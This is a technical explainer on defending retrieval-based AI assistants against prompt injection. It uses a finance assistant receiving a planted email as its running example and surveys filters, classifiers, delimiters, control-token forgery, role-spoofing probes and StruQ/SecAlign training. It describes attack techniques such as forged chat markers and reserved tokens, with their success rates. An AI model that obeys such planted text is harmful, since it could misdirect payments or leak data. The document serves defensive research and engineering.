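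This reduces the possible writers from everyone who has the address to the firm's own suppliers. It doesn't remove the threat, because a supplier's system may be compromised and the employee who matches an invoice to an order may not notice hidden text. The restriction also prevents the assistant from finding a new supplier's first invoice until someone approves it. The assistant should tell Maria that unapproved documents exist, or she may conclude that the firm owes nothing.

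An allowlist of sources does the same job for web search, but it fails when an approved site publishes other people's text. In their web count, Khodayari and colleagues found instructions placed by site operators on 179 hosts, which an allowlist could easily leave out. They found instructions in job advertisements and similar contributions on 2,058 pages but only 25 hosts. Approving one of those 25 hosts admits text from anyone who can post there, so the list should name particular sections or publishers where the site allows it. For email, the equivalent is a list of approved sender domains, which works only if the mail server verifies that messages come from them.

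### Dropping suspicious candidates

When outsiders must be able to add text to a collection, software can still remove suspicious passages after retrieval, before they reach the prompt. Simple defenses have worked poorly. Chang and colleagues reworded the user's question so that planted text would no longer match it, but on most collections the share of planted items retrieved fell by less than ten percentage points. The share returned to its original level once the attacker prepared for several wordings. A filter for improbable word sequences detected the planted text at first, but a simple change made the text look more natural than the genuine documents. Hiding random tokens had almost no effect.

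The filter in *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combines several signals. It takes the top 100 search results and scores each one for relevance, for signs of search manipulation such as repeated query terms, and for wording that resembles an instruction. It drops results that score above a threshold and replaces them with results from further down the list until it has ten. The researchers set the threshold on separate data so that the filter would drop at most 0.5% of clean results.

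The test of the filter used 300 queries about scientific claims, with four kinds of planted page for each query. Without the filter, the planted page reached the top ten in 94% of cases with keyword search, 92% with a hybrid and 85% with an older method based on word co-occurrence. With the filter, those rates fell to 16%, 15% and 14%. The filter had little effect on ordinary searches. Ranking quality fell by at most 0.0018 on the nDCG scale, and the filter dropped between 0.59% and 0.65% of clean results, slightly more than intended. If those errors were spread evenly, about one search in seventeen would lose a clean result from its top ten.

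Neither kind of signal was enough on its own. Screening only for search manipulation kept out about as many planted pages as screening for both, but lowered ranking quality by 0.111. Screening only for instruction-like wording lowered ranking quality by 0.007 but let 42% of planted pages through. The researchers did not compare these versions at the same false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much combining the signals helps.

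The filter was weakest against planted text that resembled an ordinary request. With hybrid search, half of the planted pages that asked for a judgement of sentiment still reached the top ten. This is a bad sign for business mail, where genuine requests are common. Zhou and colleagues also point out that an average error rate can hide a concentration of errors. If one supplier writes its payment terms in an unusually commanding style, the filter may drop that supplier's invoices every month even if its overall error rate is very low. The firm should count dropped passages by sender and tell Maria when the filter has dropped a passage retrieved for an answer.

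The study also did not show that the filter reduces the number of successful attacks. In a follow-up with two small models, the filter removed the planted text from 83 of 104 prompts, but the researchers confirmed no successful attacks even without the filter, so the follow-up could not show a reduction. All four kinds of planted page also appeared in the data used to develop the filter, and the attackers did not adapt to the filter. The tests left out modern embedding retrievers, the type that Chang and colleagues attacked.

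### Classifiers when planted text is rare

A more common screen is a classifier, a model trained to flag passages that contain injections. Three measures describe its performance, and *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors for web pages, defines them in the usual way. Recall is the share of attacked pages that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

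F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Yin and colleagues tested three publicly available guard models on their seven attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 reached an F1 of 96% on the override text but missed nearly every fake review and all the fake buying advice, which were the two most successful attacks in the whole pipeline. Yin and colleagues then trained Prompt Guard further on examples from 104 queries. The retrained guard averaged 96.9% (the paper's introduction gives 97.3%) on queries it had not seen. Its training included all seven kinds of attack, however, so the score is little evidence of how well it would detect a new kind.

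That test set contained equal numbers of attacked and clean documents. When the researchers used about nine clean documents for each attacked one, as in their pipeline, F1 fell to 81.2% and 29% of the alarms were false. This was mainly because the proportion of clean documents was higher. These figures suggest that the guard's error rate on clean documents hardly changed, from roughly 3% in the first test to 4% in the second.

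In a real index, planted text is much rarer than one document in ten. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of all passages that contain planted text, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) reports a detector with 99.4% recall and a 2.6% false-positive rate, one of the best published pairs of figures. Suppose Maria's firm used it to screen 100,000 passages.

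| Passages with planted instructions | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,700 | 1,300 | 97.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,940 | 2,340 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 2,597 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2,600 | 0.4% |

In the last row, the detector finds all ten planted passages, but someone has to check 2,610 alarms to find them. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be genuine at that base rate. At the rate of eight pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, the same detector would raise more than 3,000 false alarms for each true one. The firm's own rate may be higher, but a buyer who sees only an F1 score from a balanced test can't work out how many false alarms to expect.

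The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system handles flagged passages. If it silently drops them, an answer built from four passages would lose at least one genuine passage about 10% of the time, since 1 − 0.974⁴ ≈ 0.10. If it sends them to a human reviewer, the reviewer will soon stop reading carefully. It may be better to keep the passage and disable the payment tool for the rest of the session. After a false alarm, Maria would still get her answer, but any payment in that session would have to be prepared by hand.

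The choice of classifier also matters. Rai tested Meta's original Prompt-Guard-86M on the same material, and it caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless passages. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, raised no false alarms in the product-search tests. The two versions were tested on different data, so these results don't rank them, but they do show why a firm should measure a classifier's false-positive rate on a few thousand of its own invoices and emails before relying on it.

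Screening is difficult partly because the same sentence can be harmless in one place and an attack in another. For example, an instruction to delete earlier output belongs in a software manual but not in a news story. Rai's detector therefore takes the user's question as input along with the retrieved text. On 120 pairs of texts that shared one such sentence, it classified both texts correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for the best of the public classifiers. On the ordinary test set, though, including the question made little difference. Without it, recall was still 98.7% and the false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. A firm could therefore screen each document once, when it enters the index, and avoid adding the detector's 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to each request, but it would get more false alarms.

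Rai, the sole author, trained and tested the detector on text from the same language model, so the figures probably make it look better than it is. He tested no adaptive attacks, and someone who knows which classifier a firm uses can write text to pass it. *BrowseSafe++* normally leaves failed, refused and malformed responses out of its metrics, which can also make a detector look better than it is. That is reasonable when comparing detectors, but a working system still has to handle a strange document that crashes its detector. The cautious choice is to treat the document as flagged, because an attacker may have made it strange on purpose.

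Classifiers of this kind do little to stop injected data. Rai also ran his detector on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a public set of invented facts written to mislead RAG systems, and it caught 0.7% of them. The detector had learned to find instructions, and these passages contained none. The email with a false account number for Harlow Paper would pass for the same reason.

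## Labelling retrieved text in the prompt

The application's code decides how to label any passage that gets past the screens and into the prompt. A label can show the model that a passage came from outside, but the model may still follow instructions in it. Labelling can therefore lower the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which planted text achieves its aim, but not eliminate successful attacks. It does even less against injected data, such as a false account number, because the assistant could still copy it from an accurately labelled email.

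### Choosing a role

Providers agree that retrieved text doesn't belong in the system or developer message. According to OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, outside text placed there gives an attacker the most control. In its guidance for Agent Framework, a library for building agents, Microsoft trusts only the system role and treats user, assistant and tool messages as untrusted.

OpenAI advises developers to pass the text in user messages instead. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends putting it only in tool results, because Anthropic trains its Claude models to be sceptical of instructions there. OpenAI's advice is mainly a warning against developer messages, and its harmony format ranks tools below users, so tool results may be the safer place for its models too. None of the three companies reports a measured effect of this choice, so a firm should compare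 both placements on its own model.

Using the tool role adds almost no tokens, but it can require changing the pipeline. Anthropic's format links each tool result to a tool call, whereas the accounts assistant searches before it calls the model. The developer could let the model request the search, or have the code add a search request to the conversation history. Some open-weight models have no tool role. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) lists none for the Gemma and Llama models tested.

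If a model ignores the developer's instructions, they may be in the wrong role. Anthropic warns that Claude may disregard developer instructions that arrive inside a tool result, or flag them as an injection. A reminder to give amounts in sterling, for example, should therefore go in a user message after the result. The opposite mistake, giving retrieved text a role meant for instructions, is harder to notice. Microsoft warns that add-on components that supply retrieved text or chat history can insert messages under any role, including system, so an auditor should check the roles in the logged prompt as well as in the developer's code.

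### Delimiters and a written rule

Delimiters are strings that mark where a passage begins and ends. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version in which the code puts a pair of angle brackets on each side of every tool response. A sentence in the system prompt explains the brackets and tells the model not to follow instructions between them.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested delimiters and a written rule separately on agents that work through a command line. They used five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because agents were most vulnerable on them. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Delimiters naming the source type reduced this to 25.7%, and an explicit rule against following planted instructions reduced it to 14.3%. The reductions would probably be smaller in practice, since the average success rate without a defence was 19.6% over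 the whole benchmark. The attacks also came from fixed templates, so nobody was trying to get around the rule.

The effect on ordinary work depended on the model. The written rule raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion score by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 16.9. Delimiters lowered Gemma's score by 18.3 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 3.6. These measures take a few minutes to add, but a firm can't assume they are harmless to its own system.

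Anthropic's sample rule tells the model to treat instructions in retrieved content as information to report, and to mention them to the user if they seem to be aimed at the model. An accounts assistant needs a more specific rule, because every invoice contains harmless instructions. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) judges an instruction by whether whoever wrote the text has the authority to decide the matter. For example, a supplier can set the amount on its own bill, but a job applicant can't grant the HR department's approval in a CV.

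The rule for Maria's assistant could let it take an amount, a due date and a payment reference from an invoice, but forbid it from treating text in any document as a request for a tool call or as approval of a payment on the firm's behalf. If the rule is too broad, the assistant will leave out payment terms or warn Maria about ordinary invoices.

### Repeating the task after the documents

The code can also repeat the user's request after the retrieved text, a technique called sandwiching. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), sandwiching is based on the idea that planted text succeeds by distracting the model from the user's task. The version in *RAISED* adds a reminder after every tool response, so the prompt grows with each call.

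Two sets of tests from 2026 compare repetition with delimiters. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* reports results for three open-weight models against a fixed attack. Wang and colleagues used deepseek-v4-flash to run the agent and to write adaptive attacks. The model revised the planted text over up to 12 rounds.

| Model and test | Attack success, no measure | With delimiters | With task repeated | Task score without attack, no measure | With delimiters | With task repeated |
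|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, fixed attack | 26% | 23% | 15% | 62% | 70% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fixed attack | 22% | 13% | 12% | 49% | 51% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, fixed attack | 30% | 25% | 17% | 84% | 80% | 77% |
| deepseek-v4-flash, personal assistant | 50% | 25% | 21% | 83% | 80% | 74% |
| deepseek-v4-flash, customer service | 46% | 20% | 25% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| deepseek-v4-flash, command line | 44% | 38% | 22% | 82% | 78% | 69% |

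Repeating the task stopped more attacks than delimiters did in five of the six tests, though sometimes by very little. Wang and colleagues had between 45 and 87 attacks for each setting, so a gap of four or five points amounts to only a few cases. Even in the best result against adaptive attacks, one in five succeeded. Repeating the task also lowered the task score more in the adaptive tests, by 7 to 13 points compared with 2 to 4 for delimiters. It used 9% to 22% more tokens than the undefended agent, while delimiters used 9% to 14% more.

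In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human testers also defeated these measures, with 265 successful attacks against delimiters and 178 against repetition. These counts don't show how often the measures failed.

Both measures work best when the planted text looks out of place. *PARSE* (2026) points out that delimiters give the model no useful signal when planted text imitates the rest of the document. Repeating the request has a similar limit. If Maria's repeated request is to pay Harlow Paper, an email that only changes the account number doesn't conflict with it. The model could also mistake the repeated request for a new one and draft a second payment for the same invoice, so the code should word the repetition as a reminder.

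### Marking or encoding the whole passage

Delimiters appear only at the start and end of a passage, which may be long. In 2024, Microsoft researchers proposed spotlighting, a family of measures that includes delimiters and two ways of marking the text throughout. According to Microsoft's account of its defences, datamarking puts a special character between all the words, while encoding converts the passage with a standard scheme such as base64. The model can read the encoded text, which looks nothing like the surrounding prompt. In both cases, the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

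*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that attack success fell from over 50% to below 2% in the original tests. The researchers still warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking can imitate it. The results in the table are much weaker, but they come from tests of delimiters, so they don't show how well datamarking or encoding would work against today's attacks.

Marking retrieved text also has a theoretical limit, which *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes for any reversible marking. The marking must be reversible for the model to recover the text. For every way of reacting to the plain text, there is a possible model that reacts to the marked text in exactly the same way. Marking therefore cannot guarantee security on its own, and a system that uses it is secure only if its model disregards instructions in marked text.

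Base64 encoding and datamarking are both awkward for an accounts assistant. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, making a passage a third longer before tokenization. The model must then decode an account number without getting a digit wrong. Datamarking can leave stray characters in a payment reference. Ordinary code can catch both errors by checking that every number in the model's output appears in the original passage.

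Paraphrasing passages before the model reads them is less reliable. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it lowered the attack success rate by 16.3 points on average but raised it by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. It would also reword the genuine parts of an invoice, including the payment terms.

### When a document contains the marker

An outsider can copy any text label. Suppose the code ends every document with the same line of dashes. If an outsider's email contains that line, the text after it seems to be outside the document, where the written rule no longer applies.

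The code can deal with this in three ways. It can reject the passage and tell the user, although this also blocks a genuine document that happens to contain the line. It can escape the marker by changing its characters so that they no longer end the block. Anthropic recommends JSON, a data format that puts a backslash before a quotation mark inside a piece of text so that it can't close the text early. Or the code can use a new random marker for each request, which the sender of an earlier email couldn't have known. The written rule must then name the new marker each time, which may prevent the system from reusing a cached system prompt.

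Escaping stops forged markers only if it changes the characters they contain. Many applications fill in their prompts with a template library made for web pages, and *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that the library determines whether forged markers reach the model intact. HTML escaping changes angle brackets but not square brackets, while JSON escaping changes quotation marks but normally neither kind of bracket. Developers who rely on either should check what it does to the markers they use.

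Invisible characters can hide a marker from a simple search. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, removes zero-width characters and characters that reverse text direction, and replaces most control characters, but it doesn't guarantee complete protection. Removing zero-width characters can also damage Persian or Hindi text, which matters if a supplier writes in either language.

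Even perfect escaping doesn't fully solve the problem, because a language model can treat an approximate copy of a marker as real, whereas a JSON parser recognizes only the exact marker. Yang and colleagues tested five open-weight models on simple tasks such as sentiment classification, planting the same instruction with and without imitation markers. The instruction succeeded 62.5% of the time without markers and 93.0% of the time with misspelled versions of the markers that separate turns in a chat.

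### Control tokens

Imitations of the chat template's own markers (called reserved tokens or control tokens) are more dangerous. For open-weight models, the strings that stand for these tokens are public. The tokenizer, which converts text to token IDs, normally turns such a string into the reserved ID wherever it appears. If a supplier's email contains the string that opens a user turn, the model receives the same token that opens a message from Maria.

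Yang and colleagues examined 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded chat models, and every one converted at least one such string in a user message. The usual fix is a setting called split_special_tokens, which breaks these strings into ordinary tokens. It left 56.6% of the tokenizers exposed, because it covers only tokens the model's configuration declares special. The markers it misses are often those around tool calls and results. With the setting on, 85% of the Qwen tokenizers in the sample remained exposed, but none of the Meta, Google or OpenAI ones did.

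Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much the reserved tokens add to an attack. They kept the planted text identical, changed only whether its markers became reserved or ordinary tokens, and counted how often an agent called a tool the attacker had named. With ordinary tokens, attack success fell by 39 to 66 points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. It fell by only 8 points on Qwen3-8B, because that model recognised the forged turn from its wording while reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points.

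Yang and colleagues found that, when the system message contained only the task, using ordinary tokens instead of reserved ones lowered the success rate of a forged user turn only from 99.9% to 92.8%. For a forged system message, it raised the success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. The reserved tokens mattered much more once the system message included a sentence telling the model to treat the user message as data. That sentence cut the success rate of the plain planted instruction to 4.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and to zero on Ministral-3-8B. A forged turn with reserved tokens still succeeded 98.3% of the time on Llama and 99.0% on Ministral, compared with 50.0% and 23.3% with ordinary tokens.

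So a developer who tests a written rule only on plain text can badly overestimate how well it protects. Blocking this attack doesn't solve the whole problem either, as the 50% for Llama shows. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker can search for ordinary tokens that the model represents nearly the same way as a control token.

Still, code can guarantee that document text never becomes a control token, whatever the text contains. Yang and colleagues propose tokenizing document text with a version of the tokenizer that cannot produce the reserved IDs. The template then adds the genuine control tokens directly as IDs. Prompts without an attack are tokenized exactly as before, so the method does not reduce answer quality.

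Deleting or replacing the marker strings is simpler and hardly affected ordinary tasks, but it damages documents that discuss the markers. Accuracy on questions about text containing them was 2% after deletion and 23% to 24% after replacement, compared with 60% for the separate tokenizer. A finance office has little reason to keep such strings, so its assistant can hold back any invoice or email that contains one.

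### Assembling the accounts assistant's prompt

The pseudocode below prepares one passage for a model that the firm runs itself. It rejects control tokens, escapes the text and uses a random marker.

```
reserved = every ID the chat template can add,
           including tool and reasoning markers

marker = new random string for this request

function prepare(passage):
    record = {
        source: origin recorded by the receiving system,
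        title:  remove_invisible(passage.title),
        text:   remove_invisible(passage.text)
    }
    block = json_encode(record)

    if block contains marker:
        choose a new marker and start again

    ids = tokenize(block, same settings as the model server)
    if ids contains any ID in reserved:
        hold the passage, log its source and tell the user
    else:
        return marker + block + marker
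```

The title goes through the same steps as the text because the sender often chooses it. The function checks token IDs because a tokenizer can also convert altered spellings of the control strings into reserved IDs. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 variants, and 27.3% still produced a reserved ID under the default settings. The check must use the model server's settings, since the server will tokenize the text again. A firm that controls the server can also tokenize documents separately, as Yang and colleagues do. With a hosted model, the provider tokenizes the text, so the firm has to ask the provider how it handles these strings.

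Suppose Maria asks what the firm owes Harlow Paper, and one of the four retrieved passages is a stranger's email that contains a line of dashes followed by [PLANTED TEXT]. The table shows two ways to assemble the prompt.

| Part of the prompt | Badly assembled | Well assembled |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and all four passages, with a line of dashes after each | Standing instructions and the rule about documents |
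| User message | Maria's question | Maria's question |
| Tool result | None | Each passage in its own JSON record, between random markers |
| Notes from earlier sessions | In the system message, with no source | In a separate record that names a model as the writer |
| Source of the email | Missing | "Incoming email, sender not verified" |
| After the documents | Nothing | A reminder of Maria's question, under the user role |
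| Position of [PLANTED TEXT] | In the system message, after what looks like the end of the email | Inside the text field of the email's record |

The bad version gives the planted text the highest authority in the prompt and doesn't show that a stranger wrote it. The good version gives it a low-ranking role and labels its source accurately, and the line of dashes has no special meaning. The developer can reduce the exposure further by leaving out text that the answer doesn't need. OpenAI advises extracting only specific fields from outside input, and answering Maria's question takes little more than the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date.

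An auditor comparing the two versions should log token IDs as well as text. Zhan and colleagues point out that a forged marker looks the same in a text log whether the model received it as a control token or as ordinary characters.

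## Judging how well a model keeps instructions and data apart

Even when the prompt is well assembled, the model reads the stranger's whole email and may follow instructions in it. How often this happens depends on the model, so a firm choosing one for its accounts assistant needs a measure of how well each model separates instructions from data. That measure shouldn't give a high score to a model just because it follows few instructions of any kind.

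### The separation score

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed running each test twice. The tester takes a short instruction that has nothing to do with the task. In one run it goes among the instructions, where the model should carry it out. In the other it goes in the data, where the model should only process it. The more the outputs differ, the better the model separates the two. The separation score of a model *g* is

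sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *s* is the task, *d* the data and *x* the test instruction. The model takes two inputs, instructions first and data second. D measures the distance between two probability distributions of outputs, and E is the average over many tests. A model that just joined its two inputs would behave the same way in both runs and score zero.

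Nobody can list every possible output of a language model, so the researchers also defined a version that anyone can compute. It uses test instructions with a one-word answer that is very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a remark about a product launch, and the test instruction asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question. Counting such words gives two figures:

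separation = (tests where the word appears only when *x* is among the instructions) / (tests where it appears when *x* is among the instructions)

utility = (tests where the word appears when *x* is among the instructions) / (all tests)

Suppose an auditor tries this on Maria's assistant, asking it to summarise 100 emails.

| When the assistant answered the test question | Emails |
|---|---|
| Only when it was among the instructions | 60 |
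| In both places | 20 |
| Only when it was in the email | 5 |
| Never | 15 |

The assistant answered the question in 80 of the 100 tests when it was among the instructions, so utility is 80%. In 60 of those 80, the assistant ignored the copy in the email, so separation is 60/80, or 75%. The separation score leaves out five failures in which the assistant answered only the planted copy. The assistant answered the planted question in 25 of the 100 emails, and the auditor should report that rate as well.

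Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 tests on nine models that are now several generations old. They put the instructions in the system role and the data in the user role. They then tried adding a written rule, using the best of several for each model. They also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The table shows four of the models and the average for the seven open ones.

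| Model | Separation, no measure | With a rule | Fine-tuned | Utility, no measure | With a rule | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | – | 83.3% | 96.6% | – |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 51.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 69.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Average, open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

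Separation scores should be read alongside utility. With a rule in the prompt, Gemma-2B reached 92% separation but answered only 15% of the questions it should have answered. Fine-tuning raised separation in every case but lowered average utility by almost 18 points.

Even with a score of 95.3%, GPT-4 answered about 400 planted questions after an explicit rule against doing so. GPT-4 also wrote much of the test material, which may have helped it. The low scores without a rule are partly due to the choice of roles, since developers train models to answer users. All of these tests used plain questions that weren't designed to get past a defence, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

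### How models tell who wrote a text

The separation score measures how often a model fails, but not why. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer the source of a text largely from how it reads, even when the role label indicates a different source. They call the result role confusion.

To test this, they built role probes. A role probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, and estimates which role the token belongs to. The researchers took ordinary web text and placed each passage under five labels in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. The words were identical under every label, so the probe could learn only the trace that the label leaves in the activations. For a token *t* with activations *h*, its output for the user role is

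Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*)

The researchers then applied the probes to text whose style and label conflicted. They took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages under the tool label, as if a tool had returned them. In four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the label governed the activations, Userness would have dropped to almost nothing.

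Removing the labels had just as little effect. In one conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% on the probe for reasoning with the labels in place and 83% without them.

The next test compared these readings with the agent's behaviour. The agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to send out a private file. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the surrounding text across 212 framings, which changed what it implied about the command's source. They measured Userness on the command alone, before the model produced any output. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file in 2% of cases in the band with the lowest Userness and 70% in the band with the highest.

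The system role has a similar weakness. The probability the probe assigned to the system role fell steadily with distance from the start of the prompt, even where the researchers had inserted system labels. If Maria's firm keeps adding to its standing instructions, the later ones may influence the model less than the developer expects.

### What the probes can and cannot establish

A probe trained only on labels also responds to style, which is good evidence that style and labels affect the same internal feature. But a probe reads only one pattern in the activations, and the model could also record the label in another.

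There is some evidence that models represent the difference between instructions and data internally. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using prompts chosen so that the wording alone didn't reveal the answer. In ordinary models, the classifiers could do this reliably from the activations after several layers. Ye and colleagues used different models and prompts, but this result makes it hard to accept their claim that "the boundary does not exist in latent space".

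The rise from 2% to 70% also doesn't prove that Userness causes the agent to obey. A framing that raises Userness might make the command more persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that Userness still predicted success among framings that claimed the same role. It would be stronger evidence if changing the activations directly changed the behaviour. Firms also shouldn't treat the 70% as an estimate of what to expect, because it comes from the most effective part of a set of framings written for the experiment.

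Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, study role spoofing, their term for planted text that poses as a message from the user. They asked models whether a given snippet came from a tool result and tested two kinds of cue separately. In one test, they merged several genuine messages into one, so that the content suggested the wrong sender. In the other, they surrounded random web text with imitations of the chat template's markers, so that only the structure was misleading.

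Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made a mistake with misleading content but failed on false structure. GPT-5.4 failed more often on misleading content. Style is therefore only one of the cues models use, and its importance varies by model.

A model could reliably identify the role of a piece of text by finding the last genuine control token and reading the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues suggest that models don't learn this rule because they don't need it in training. In ordinary conversations, users write like users and tools return text that looks like tool output, so content and superficial structure predict the role almost perfectly unless someone forges them.

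Role probes can also serve as detectors. The software assigns each message its role, so it can flag any part of a tool result whose activations look like those of a user's message. Edelman and colleagues trained such probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens, and the probes separated clean text from spoofed text almost perfectly. At false-positive rates of up to 1%, they did better than probes trained on real injections. Asking the model who had sent each passage also worked at first, but an attacker could plant text that told the model how to answer.

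The detector only detects role spoofing, so it would miss an instruction that doesn't pose as Maria's. It also requires access to activations, so unless a firm runs the model itself, the provider would have to run the probes. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

### Harmless text that reads like an instruction

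Role confusion can happen without an attacker. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a document contains leftover editorial notes, formatting hints or remarks addressed to somebody else. Their benchmark, DistractionIF, gives the model one task, such as translation or information extraction, and a document with three of these distractions. A response passes only if it completes the task, ignores all three distractions and keeps the right format.

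Larger models in the Qwen3 family did worse. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. The strict scoring makes this gap wider than the gap for a single distraction. If the models made no other mistakes and their errors were independent, they would have ignored each distraction about 87% and 72% of the time (the cube roots of their pass rates).

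Su and colleagues suggest that larger models look for structure in the document and take stray remarks as guidance about what the user wants. Zverev and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in 2024, when GPT-3.5 separated instructions from data better than GPT-4 without a written rule. They thought weaker models might struggle to do two tasks at once.

Reasoning lowered the scores of the dense Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and use all of them for each token. It raised the scores of the three models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger of these three also have more parameters in total than the dense models, so the effects of size and design are hard to separate. Leading commercial models from late 2025 generally did better than the open ones, but none resisted every distraction.

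To explain the decline, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. They divided the perplexity of distracted answers by that of correct ones. The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.30 in the one with 32 billion parameters, so the distracted answers were closer in predictability to the correct ones for the larger model. However, the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model. Their perplexity may be lower for bigger models in the same family because those models write in a similar way.

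The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 generated examples with reinforcement learning, rewarding each response for the share of the five criteria it met. The pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the task and document shared a message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Scores on two general tests of instruction following rose slightly. The training examples came from the same process as the test, so gains on a firm's own documents could be smaller.

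A model that resists malicious text well may still act on harmless requests in invoices and emails, so an auditor needs a separate set of ordinary documents to measure how often it acts on them.

### Training models to ignore instructions in data

Instruction-hierarchy training, developed by Wallace and colleagues, is one of several methods developers have tried for training models to separate instructions from data. OpenAI reportedly used it in GPT-4o mini. In one outside test, a simple hand-written attack in a tool result succeeded against that model 1% of the time.

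The test comes from Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) in *SecAlign*. They could use the model only through its public interface, so they couldn't try attacks that need access to its internals. OpenAI had released no implementation of the training, so they also couldn't measure its effect or drawbacks on a model of their own.

StruQ, short for structured queries, is an open method with two types of input, a prompt and data. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, combined reserved delimiters with training that gives them a meaning. Software removes any copies of the delimiters from the data, repeating the process until none remain. The training set starts as an ordinary collection of instructions, data and good answers, which the researchers changed as follows:

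- Half of the examples stay as they are, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.
- A quarter have an instruction from another example added to the data.
- A quarter have the same kind of addition, preceded by text that makes the first task look finished.

Examples that have no data stay unchanged. The correct answer is always the answer to the original instruction. If *x* is the altered input and *y*₊ the correct answer, training minimises

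L = −log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*)

The researchers used the usual fine-tuning loss, which makes the correct answer more likely. Answer quality changed little. In a standard comparison with a reference model, the share of answers that a judge preferred went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama-7B and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral-7B. The researchers had to fine-tune all the parameters of each model and go through the data three times.

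The loss has a gap, because it doesn't directly penalise the answer that an attacker wants. SecAlign adds that penalty. Each training example has an input with a planted instruction, the correct answer *y*₊ and the wrong answer *y*₋, which responds to the planted instruction. Nobody has to write the wrong answers, since each planted instruction comes from another example that already has one. The loss is that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers:

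L = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] )

In this formula, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 2 and lowers that of the wrong one by 20, the bracket becomes 22 and the loss falls to about 0.11. In tests on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the wrong answer to −140, and SecAlign lowered it to −300.

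The table gives the success rates of the strongest attacks. Optimised attacks use software to search for effective text, sometimes with full access to the model.

| Model | Training | Hand-written attacks | Optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 96% | 97% |
| Llama-7B | StruQ | 1% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 96% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 2% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | Over 50% | 89% |
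| Mistral-7B-Instruct | StruQ | Near zero | 27% |
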